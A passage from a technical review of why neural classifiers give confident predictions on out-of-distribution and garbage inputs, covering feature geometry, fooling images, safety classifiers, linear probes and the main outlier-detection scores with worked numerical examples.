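where θ is the angle between the feature vector and wᵢ − wⱼ. The cosine can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed ||wᵢ − wⱼ||√n. With 768 features, a common width for transformers, √n is 27.7. If the weight-difference norm is 0.5, the largest possible gap is 13.9, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.999999 with two classes.

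| Cosine between features and weight difference | Logit gap | Confidence with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 0.999999 |

The first row shows the typical cosine for a random direction in 768 dimensions, so a feature vector with a random direction gets low confidence. But if the network gives its training examples a confidence of 0.999, their features have a cosine of about 0.5, and any garbage input whose features have the same cosine also gets 0.999. Doubling the weight-difference norm to 1 halves the cosine needed for that confidence to 0.25, and ordinary training tends to enlarge the weights.

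*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related bound for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared loss. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit far from the data, but a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it below a finite bound for every training set and every input. In experiments on one-dimensional functions, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with one normalisation layer soon levelled off, and the position of that layer made little difference.

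Outputs that are stable in this sense can still be large. The bound of Ziomek and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of training examples and depends on how training sets the weights. They also prove that the outputs of a network with layer normalisation have no common upper limit across all the sets of weights that fit the training data equally well.

Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about divergence to regression networks without normalisation. They cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the predictions of convolutional and transformer networks tended towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. Rocha and colleagues attribute this partly to normalisation and partly to distant inputs producing such weak features that the prediction depends on little more than the output layer's bias.

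## Where real and deliberately chosen outliers land

The theorem about scaled inputs has limited relevance to images, because pixel values have a maximum. For an image of ordinary brightness, confidence depends on the feature vector that the hidden layers compute. Images unrelated to the training classes often get short feature vectors and moderate confidence. Some, however, get feature vectors much like those of a trained class, and a deliberate search can find images that the network classifies with more confidence than almost any real image.

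### Extrapolation and overlap

A garbage input can get high confidence through extrapolation or overlap. In extrapolation, its feature vector z lies outside the clusters of training features but far from every decision boundary. In overlap, z lies inside the cluster of a trained class. A score that measures distance from the training features can detect extrapolation, but no score computed from z alone can detect overlap, because the garbage input and a real member of the class have practically the same z.

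Suppose a classifier has ten evenly spaced weight vectors of length 1 and no biases. Part of z lies along one weight vector, at an angle θ to z, and the rest of z is perpendicular to all ten. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−(10/9) ||z|| cos θ))

| Input | Feature norm | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| Outlier without the trained features | 5 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
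| Overlap | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| Extrapolation in a familiar direction | 20 | 0.9 | above 0.9999999 |
| Extrapolation in an unfamiliar direction | 30 | 0.3 | 0.9996 |

The norms and cosines here are invented, but an experiment has to measure both, because confidence alone can't distinguish overlap from a long feature vector in an unfamiliar direction.

### Hidden layers as a filter

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* explains why unrelated images tend to get short feature vectors. Training makes the hidden layers of a deep network act as a filter for features that distinguish the trained classes. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when an image patch matches its weights. An unrelated image contains few matching patches, and they rarely appear in the combinations that occur in training, so its feature vector tends to be short, to point in an unusual direction, or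 both.

Pearce and colleagues checked this in a LeNet with 64 features, trained on three classes of digits. Digits of the same class produced consistent patterns of activation, while pictures of clothing produced weaker activations in unusual combinations. In ResNet-18 networks trained on five image datasets, outliers also tended to have smaller feature norms and smaller cosines with the nearest weight vector.

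Leaving biases aside, shrinking a feature vector's norm lowers confidence however the weight vectors are arranged. Reducing its cosine with the predicted class's weight vector reliably lowers confidence only if the weight vectors are well spaced. For example, suppose the three weight vectors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A feature vector at (1, 0) points along one of them and has a confidence of 0.665. Turning it 26° to (0.9, −0.44) raises the confidence to 0.70, because it moves away from (0, 1) faster than from (1, 0). With two or three evenly spaced weight vectors, such a turn always lowers confidence.

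This helps explain the frozen-weight experiment, where evenly spaced weights gave a far higher AUROC (0.989) than uneven ones (0.74 at most). When Pearce and colleagues let the network learn its last layer, it reached 0.986. Its training loss was 0.011, about as low as the 0.014 with evenly spaced weights, while the uneven arrangements had losses between 0.079 and 0.360. Minimizing the loss in ordinary training therefore favors a good arrangement. One flaw in the experiment is that the weights in the arrangement with the lowest AUROC weren't really frozen, because training failed unless they changed along the way.

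Depth seems to strengthen the filter. When networks were trained on either digits or clothing and tested on the other, adding convolutional layers soon stopped improving accuracy but kept raising the AUROC. Units in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, and an unrelated image is less likely to contain a whole matching part than a matching edge.

A stricter test uses random inputs instead of another dataset. Pearce and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on them. There are 2⁸¹ such images, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. They drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) at random and inspected the five that received the highest confidence for each digit. All were noisy but contained strokes resembling the predicted digit.

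So the garbage images that the classifier was most confident about in this sample had something in common with the class, as the filter account predicts. But the sample covered less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible images, and nearly all random images look like even static, so an image that makes the classifier extrapolate strongly could easily be too rare to turn up.

### Predictions that move towards a constant

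If the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink, the prediction should depend less on the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that it moves towards the "optimal constant solution", the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a softmax classifier, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

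With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction gives each class 0.1, so moving towards it lowers confidence. But if 90% of the training examples belonged to one class, moving towards the constant prediction would lead to a confidence of 0.9 in that class.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10, with artificial corruptions of the test images
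- 200 ImageNet classes, with sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes
- product photographs of office and household objects, with the same objects in clip art, paintings and ordinary photographs
- two sets of broad ImageNet categories, one of living things and one of objects, with new subtypes of each category
- skin lesions, with images of patients from other countries
- faces, with blurred images
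- Amazon reviews, with reviews by other users

The image networks were convolutional, and the review network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Kang and colleagues measured how far each test set had shifted by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. The more easily the simple classifier could distinguish a test set from the training data, the closer the predictions tended to be to the constant.

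Most of these test inputs belong to known classes and merely look different, so they are weaker evidence about garbage inputs. Kang and colleagues also kept only the Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified, in order to strengthen the shift. This probably made the results fit the hypothesis better, because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway, which would bring those predictions closer to the constant.

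In the proposed mechanism, the later weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and training features lie mostly in those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The biases, which don't depend on the input, make up a growing share of what remains, and their combined effect is close to the constant prediction.

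Suppose a layer responds to a single direction. A feature vector of length 10 in that direction produces a signal of 10, but a vector of the same length at 80° to that direction produces only 1.7. If this signal were the logit gap between two classes, confidence would fall from 0.99995 to 0.85.

Kang and colleagues measured both parts in a small digit network as they rotated the digits, and in a ResNet-20 as they added noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions that the next layer responds to. Setting the signal to zero near the output left a prediction close to the constant. They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation.

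Their theorem covers deep ReLU networks trained to separate two classes. As these networks become deeper and wider, training pushes each weight matrix towards responding to a single direction. An input then produces a large output only if, at every layer, its features have a substantial component in that layer's direction. The theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that confidence approaches 1 as inputs grow without limit.

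Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions, in which the features grew. Adversarial digits had larger norms than ordinary digits throughout the network, and their predictions were farther from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces shrank the features, but adding speckled noise enlarged them, and the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise contained a trained feature even though it looked nothing like a face.

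When a network does revert to a constant prediction, its training target determines whether that prediction is useful. A softmax classifier has no output for abstaining, so its constant prediction still assigns the input to a class. In one experiment, the networks instead predicted a reward: +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. These networks abstained more often as test images became less familiar. This behavior depends on the features shrinking, so it offers no protection in cases like the speckled faces.

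### How much each cause contributes

Some unrelated images produce activations that overlap with those of a training class. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. The digits' activations matched those of real boots.

To estimate how often each cause is to blame, they trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as outliers. They divided the shortfall from a perfect AUROC into parts by comparing several scores:

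1. The baseline is the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes.
2. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the entropy separates inputs whose confidence the computer had rounded to exactly 1. Any improvement counts as the cost of this rounding.
3. A density score, from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features, is high for feature vectors outside the clusters. Any further improvement counts as the cost of extrapolation.
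4. Whatever shortfall remains counts as the cost of overlap.

The rounding cost nothing in these networks. The other parts, in hundredths of AUROC, were as follows:

| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.985 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.932 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
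| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table misprints the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7. It should be 10.7, which follows from the density AUROC of 0.893 and is the only value that gives the stated mean of 7.4. The table's caption also contradicts both the figures and the paper's conclusion that overlap matters most, because it lists the rounding as the dominant cause in these networks.

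The averages hide a difference between datasets. Extrapolation did far more harm than overlap on the two simple greyscale datasets, but overlap did more harm on the three colour datasets, and almost nine times as much on CIFAR-100. Extrapolation is therefore a minor cause on average but the main one for the kind of digit classifier in which Goodfellow and colleagues first measured confidence on noise.

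The division also depends on how good the density score is. If the Gaussians fit the clusters badly, outliers that the score misses count as overlap even though a better score might catch them. The extrapolation column also includes losses from familiar images that are ambiguous, for which low confidence is correct. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density score to maximise its AUROC, which requires example outliers, so a user without any might do worse.

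Pretraining nearly removed both causes. An EfficientNet-B1 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned separately on five datasets: satellite photographs, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. With the other four datasets as outliers each time, entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.995 and the density score reached 1.000. A network that has learned more varied features can separate unrelated images in more ways. But a bean leaf looks nothing like a satellite photograph, so this test was easier than separating similar classes.

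### Noise before and after a search

Ordinary classifiers tested on noise show how incomplete the move towards a constant can be. In 2018, Hein and colleagues made noise images of normal brightness, half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform random values. They blurred all of them and stretched the result to the full range of pixel values. They then searched near each noise image for one that received more confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for ordinary networks, without the noise training that they propose as a remedy:

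| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Confidence on adjusted noise | AUROC, noise | AUROC, adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Unadjusted noise received less confidence than real images in every case, as the filter account predicts. But if the networks had fully reverted to the average label distribution, their confidence would have been about 0.1 with ten equally common classes and 0.01 with a hundred. The measured values range from 0.46 to 0.83, so the networks' outputs remained far from that average despite the tendency Kang and colleagues found.

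Confidence also did not consistently rise or fall with distance from the training data in input space. The MNIST network gave handwritten letters an average confidence of 0.821, clothing 0.654, greyscale photographs 0.492 and noise 0.463. Letters share strokes with digits, so shared features may have raised the network's confidence. The CIFAR-10 network gave noise higher confidence than house numbers (0.800) or photographs from CIFAR-100 (0.764), even though the CIFAR-100 photographs resemble its training data much more than noise does.

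After the search, the noise still had no visible structure like that of the training images, but average confidence rounded to 1.000 on all four datasets. The AUROC values near zero are more informative than the confidence itself. An AUROC of 0.031 means that a random adjusted noise image received lower confidence than a random test digit only about 3% of the time. If the adjusted images had landed among the features of ordinary digits, their confidence should have been about typical for digits, with an AUROC nearer 0.5. Their higher confidence points to extrapolation, but this is an inference from the scores because Hein and colleagues didn't report the feature vectors.

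### Fooling images

A longer search can move far from its starting image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered images and kept those the network classified more confidently. They tested a LeNet trained on digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. Some searches altered pixels independently, which produced static, while others built patterned images from lines, repetition and symmetry.

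Static and regular images both fooled the digit network easily. Its median confidence reached 99.99%, although the images looked nothing like handwritten digits. AlexNet's median confidence on static was only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, though its confidence passed 99% for 45 of them. On regular images, its median was 88.11%, about the same as on natural photographs, after a quarter as many rounds of search.

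The regular images often contained something a person could recognise once they knew the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars. The search had produced features that distinguish a class from the others, without the rest of the object. A classifier only needs to detect such features to achieve a low training loss.

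Many images repeated one such feature over and over, and confidence often fell slightly when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies. This is consistent with a network that adds up evidence for a class wherever it occurs, even when a person would count the repetition as evidence against the class, as with a dozen pairs of fox ears. More copies would then lengthen the part of z that favours the class.

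The search did worst on dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an image with the features of one spaniel also raises the logits of similar spaniels, so the gap to the runner-up stays small and the softmax can't assign high confidence to a single breed. The other is that the network was trained on more images of dogs and cats and was therefore harder to fool.

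Some fooling images also received at least 99.99% confidence from a second network with different initial weights or a different design, while others fooled only the network used in the search. The images that transfer are better evidence of features shared with the class. Nguyen and colleagues measured outputs, not feature vectors, so we don't know how much any one image's features overlap with those of the class. AlexNet is obsolete, but in 2025 Gupta, Adami and Dolson found almost blank images that reveal the same weakness in much larger classifiers.

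Classifiers with similarly high test accuracy can be confident on very different inputs. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained a family of digit classifiers that differ in one exponent, n. With a small n, the classifier behaves like a ReLU network and combines many partial features. With a large n, it compares the image with stored patterns that resemble whole digits. Test error was between 1.4% and 1.8% for every n reported. Krotov and Hopfield also started from noise and changed it to favour each class, which produced meaningless speckles with n = 2 or 3 and plausible handwritten digits with n = 20 or 30.

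### Why a search succeeds where chance fails

Unrelated images and random noise test a classifier's typical behavior on outliers, while a search for high-confidence outliers tests the worst case. The difference grows with the number of pixels. As with adversarial examples, changing each of n pixels by ε in the direction that raises a logit gap shifts the gap by about εmn, where m is the typical size of a pixel's weight. If the sign of each change is random, most of the effects cancel and the shift is about εm√n.

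For a 784-pixel digit, a chosen change is therefore 28 times as effective as a random one. With ε = 0.3 and m = 0.05, a random change shifts the gap by about 0.4, and a chosen change shifts it by 11.8. Starting from a tie between two classes, the random change gives a confidence of about 0.60 and the chosen change gives 0.99999. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a chosen change is 55 times as effective as a random one.

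This explanation reconciles most of the measurements. Unrelated images usually lack the features that lengthen z in a class's direction, so the network tends to be less confident on them than on real images. A few share enough of those features to land in or near a class's cluster. Inputs of ordinary size can still be changed in directions that lengthen z, and a search finds those directions even though random changes almost never follow them. High confidence on unadjusted noise, such as the 0.825 in the CIFAR-10 network, is harder to explain this way. Blurred noise may happen to contain patches of colour and texture that the network uses, but nobody has shown this for these networks.

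### Image transformers

Not all newer image classifiers produce small features for outliers. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared detection scores on several networks trained on ImageNet, averaging over five sets of outliers. The networks included Swin-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network.

| Score | AUROC, Swin-B | AUROC, ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.818 | 0.743 |
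| Overall size of the logits | 0.625 | 0.873 |

The second score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. If outliers reliably had weaker features, this score should separate them well from ImageNet images. It did in ConvNeXt-B, but in Swin-B it was only a little better than chance. Two detectors that modify the input or the activations before scoring did even worse on Swin-B, with AUROCs of 0.464 and 0.285, which means they usually gave outliers scores indicating more familiarity than those of real ImageNet images.

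Distance to the nearest training features gave an AUROC of 0.870 on Swin-B, compared with 0.818 for softmax confidence. By the method Pearce and colleagues used, about 0.05 of softmax's 0.18 shortfall from a perfect AUROC would be due to extrapolation and the remaining 0.13 to overlap. But the advantage of distance depends on the threshold. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, 69% of outliers were wrongly accepted using distance, compared with 61% using softmax confidence.

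Some of the apparent overlap arose just before the last layer, where these networks average each feature across positions in the image. A feature that is strong in one place can have the same average as one that is weak everywhere. When Hassan and colleagues added a measure of how much each feature varies across positions, the AUROC of the distance score on Swin-B rose to 0.916 and the share of outliers accepted fell to 37%. Many outliers that overlapped with real images after averaging were therefore distinguishable before it.

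*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar split for ViT-B/16, another transformer trained on ImageNet. Detectors that use distances or detailed statistics of the features stayed comparatively robust, while those that reshape activations got substantially worse. This also suggests that part of the failure is extrapolation, because a distance score can only detect outliers that lie away from the training features.

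Using features from an earlier layer can improve accuracy on shifted data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear classifiers on different layers of pretrained vision transformers. When the new images differed strongly from the pretraining data, classifiers on intermediate layers were more accurate than those on the final layers. Overlap would explain this, because final layers may discard distinctions that pretraining didn't need. But the comparison measured accuracy on new tasks, not confidence on garbage inputs, so it can't confirm that explanation.

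### Text classifiers

Overlap is unusually easy to see in text because the same word can have two meanings. *NOISE REDUCTION IN BERT NER MODELS FOR CLINICAL ENTITY EXTRACTION* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a transformer that finds biomarkers in medical notes. The model correctly labelled "ER" a biomarker in a sentence about "ER positive" breast cancer, where "ER" means estrogen receptor. But it gave the same label, with a probability of 0.999, to "ER" in a note about a patient with chest pain, where the term meant emergency room.

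The model made this confident error even though it had a class for words that are not biomarkers. Jiwani and colleagues partly blame the softmax, but a shared abbreviation is a simpler explanation than a feature vector far beyond the training data. The probabilities given to the surrounding words helped to separate the two cases. Words near the real biomarker, such as "positive" and "carcinoma", also received small biomarker probabilities, while every other word in the other sentence received none. A second model that used such patterns removed between 50% and 90% of false positives across several clinical tasks.

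Safety classifiers, which label language model prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, also make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often they were wrong with more than 90% confidence on benchmarks held out from training. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate, made these errors at a substantially higher rate than LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average calibration error (0.0875). These results show overconfidence on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they don't include the positions of the feature vectors, so the cause could be extrapolation or overlap.

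### Linear probes on model activations

A linear probe is a small linear classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations. It has exactly the same geometry as a two-class last layer, with the larger model serving as the hidden layers.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests. On an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. This looks like overlap between the harmful and harmless classes, since a question about how to kill a computer process shares words and probably activations with a violent one. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of these prompts, but a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another.

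The same probes, trained on a base model, ranked prompts about as well on two models derived from it, even though further training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by up to 35°. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old direction would still capture about 82% of the distance between the two groups. A moderate rotation weakens the signal, whereas overlap puts harmless prompts on the wrong side of the hyperplane.

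Probes for truthfulness have a related problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that these probes fail on simple changes such as negation. It also cites Marks and Tegmark's explanation that a probe may detect features that merely accompany truth in its training data. A false statement with those features would then overlap with true ones along the probe's direction, even if their full activations differ.

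Language-proficiency probes seem to fail in the same way. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that performance dropped 37.9% on texts from outside the training collections, and concludes that the probes had relied on language and topic. An essay on a topic common among advanced learners could get a high score regardless of its quality.

For some probes, the cause of the errors is still unclear. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes that estimate a model's chance of answering correctly worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A long input could push activations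 beyond the range seen in training, which would be extrapolation, or it could mix so much material that harmful and harmless inputs produce overlapping activations. Measuring how far the misclassified activations lie from the training activations would help distinguish these explanations.

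## Detecting outliers with scores from the trained network

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The scores in this section come from an ordinary trained classifier and need no retraining. Some use only the logits, while others compare the feature vector z with stored features of the training data. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then report the false-acceptance rate, the share of outliers it also accepts.

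The earlier three-class example shows how each score changes as z moves outward. Along one weight vector, the logits at radius r are r, −r/2 and −r/2. Suppose each class's training features cluster at radius 3 along that class's weight vector.

| Score | r = 1 | r = 3 (training data) | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.691 | 0.978 | 0.9999994 | above 0.9999999 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.12 | 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻¹⁸ |
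| Confidence at temperature 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.978 |
| Maximum logit | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Energy | −1.37 | −3.02 | −10.00 | −30.00 |
| Mean logit gap | 1.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 45 |
| Distance to nearest class mean | 2 | 0 | 7 | 27 |

The point at r = 30 looks more familiar than the training data on the first six scores. Only the distance rises as the point moves away from the cluster.

### Softmax confidence and entropy

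The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, rejects an input if its maximum softmax probability, maxₖ pₖ, is too low. Their method remains the baseline for new detectors. The method fails on any outlier that lies far from every boundary. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence in the example rounds to exactly 1 beyond about r = 12, so the score can't rank the points past that radius.

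Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. With 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if one other class has the remaining probability and 4.15 if the other 999 classes share it equally. Entropy can therefore distinguish between inputs with the same confidence, but it still falls to zero as z moves away from the boundaries.

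### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence at every radius. At r = 30, a temperature of 10 gives a confidence of 0.978, the same as a temperature of 1 at r = 3. But the detector has to apply the same temperature to the training data, whose confidence falls to 0.44, so the detector still rates the distant point as more familiar than the training data.

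With two classes, temperature never changes the ranking of inputs by confidence. With more classes it can, because a high temperature gives more weight to classes below the runner-up. Suppose input A's largest logit exceeds the other two by 2 and 10, and input B's exceeds both others by 3. At a temperature of 1, B has the higher confidence, 0.909 compared with 0.881 for A. At a temperature of 10, A has the higher confidence, 0.457 compared with 0.403 for B.

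ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ ln maxₖ pₖ)

ODIN slightly changes each input to raise the probability of the predicted class. This helps if the change raises the softmax score more for familiar images than for outliers, and in the paper's experiments it widened the difference between their scores. The benefit depends on the hidden layers. In a two-class linear classifier, the change adds the same amount to every input's logit gap, so ODIN ranks inputs exactly as ordinary confidence does.

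### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit, maxₖ (wₖ·z + bₖ), keeps the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a smoothed version called the energy:

E = −T ln Σ exp(logitₖ / T)

Familiar inputs should have low energy. At T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. At r = 3 in the example, this is −3.02 + 3 = −0.02, so the two large terms almost cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

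In 2020 tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score reduced the false-acceptance rate from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six outlier sets. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, house numbers and textures.

On the ray in the example, energy falls from −3.02 to −30, so it has the same weakness as confidence. It can also miss outliers that confidence would detect. At r = 30 on the boundary between two classes, the logits are 15, 15 and −30. The softmax confidence is 0.5, which would lead to rejection, but the energy is −15.7, well below that of the training data.

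Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks the density of the data because training lowers the energy of training examples. This is partly right, since a small training step would lower the energy of every correctly classified example if it could move the logits directly. But the loss has no term for inputs outside the training set, and adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the energy without changing the loss.

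Energy also can't define a density in the three-class example. The density would have to be proportional to exp(−E), which grows without limit along each weight vector, so its integral is infinite. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the integral is infinite with high probability for piecewise linear classifiers.

### Logit gaps

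Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average the gaps between the largest logit and all the others:

LogitGap = Σ (largest logit − logitⱼ) / (K − 1)

They found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tends to give familiar images a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than outliers. The lowest logits are mostly noise, so the final version of their score uses only the N largest. They choose N using at most 100 familiar images and simulated outliers. In their tests on CLIP, this score detected outliers better than softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy.

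Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap has a false-acceptance rate no higher than that of softmax confidence at any temperature above 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At such temperatures, softmax confidence is almost exactly 1/K plus a term proportional to the full LogitGap, so the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same way. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about ordinary temperatures, where support for LogitGap has to come from experiments.

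### Energy in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use energy to adjust the size of this set. They multiply each class's score by a softplus of the negative energy, ln(1 + exp(−E)) in its simplest form, and include the classes whose scores are then below a threshold. Lower energy raises the scores, so the set is smaller.

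On CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, this reduced the average set size from 25.8 to 22.9 classes with one standard scoring rule and from 30.9 to 23.6 with another. At 90% coverage, the sizes barely changed. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to garbage inputs, because they have no true class, but a large set can still serve as a warning.

Whether the warning appears depends on the features. In the three-class example, the multiplier is 1.6 at r = 1, 3.1 at r = 3 and 30 at r = 30. The threshold is looser for an outlier with short features than for the training data, which tends to enlarge the outlier's set. For a distant outlier, the threshold is about ten times stricter than for the training data.

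### Distance to the training features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. Its square is

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The nearest-neighbour score needs no such model. As *MM++* (2026) writes it, the distance is ||z − z₍ₖ₎||, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training feature vector. In principle, both distances should detect extrapolation.

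In practice, the Mahalanobis distance is unreliable. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, with scenes from the SUN collection as outliers. The AUROC was 0.369 with a ResNet-50 and 0.228 with MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.895 and 0.878 in the same tests.

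*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this variation to feature norms. In several networks, the norms varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts. Mahalanobis distance tended to increase with the norm, whether or not the image resembled the training data. Black or single-colour images often produce weak activations, and therefore small norms, so the detector accepted them.

A score based on distance to the class mean can rate a short feature vector as familiar, because typical members of a class lie far from the mean in high dimensions. Suppose there are 512 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 around the class mean. A typical training example lies about √512, or 22.6, from the mean. If the mean has length 10, an all-zero feature vector lies only 10 away, closer than almost any training example.

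Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm before fitting the means and covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models, but normalising also removes r from the score. In the three-class example, the points at r = 3 and r = 30 become identical, so the detector misses extrapolation in a familiar direction. The usual nearest-neighbour detector also normalises features and has the same limitation.

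No score computed from z can detect overlap, with or without normalisation. Logit scores fail more often than distances because, as *CORE* (2026) points out, they depend only on the part of z that the classifier uses. A distance can also reflect differences in the rest of z, but it can't recover a difference that the hidden layers have removed.

### Why ordinary outliers often rank correctly

Few benchmark outliers resemble the point at r = 30. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that cross-entropy training lengthens the feature vectors of training images. The feature vectors of unrelated images tend to stay shorter.

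In the three-class example, an outlier at r = 1 has a confidence of at most 0.69 and an energy of at least −1.37, whatever its direction. Both scores correctly rank it as less familiar than the training data at r = 3, so they can have a high AUROC on such outliers even though they fail completely at r = 30. The AUROC depends on which outliers the test contains, so a high value doesn't carry over to inputs found by searching for high confidence.

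### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better formula can't solve the problem, because neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether z is unusual, and logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain.

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both familiar images and outliers. They used four ImageNet networks and three outlier sets. The oracle couldn't completely separate the harder sets from the familiar images. They count the gap between its AUROC and a perfect one as error that no feature score can remove. The test shows this only for linear scores, though, since a curved boundary might separate some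 of the remaining inputs.

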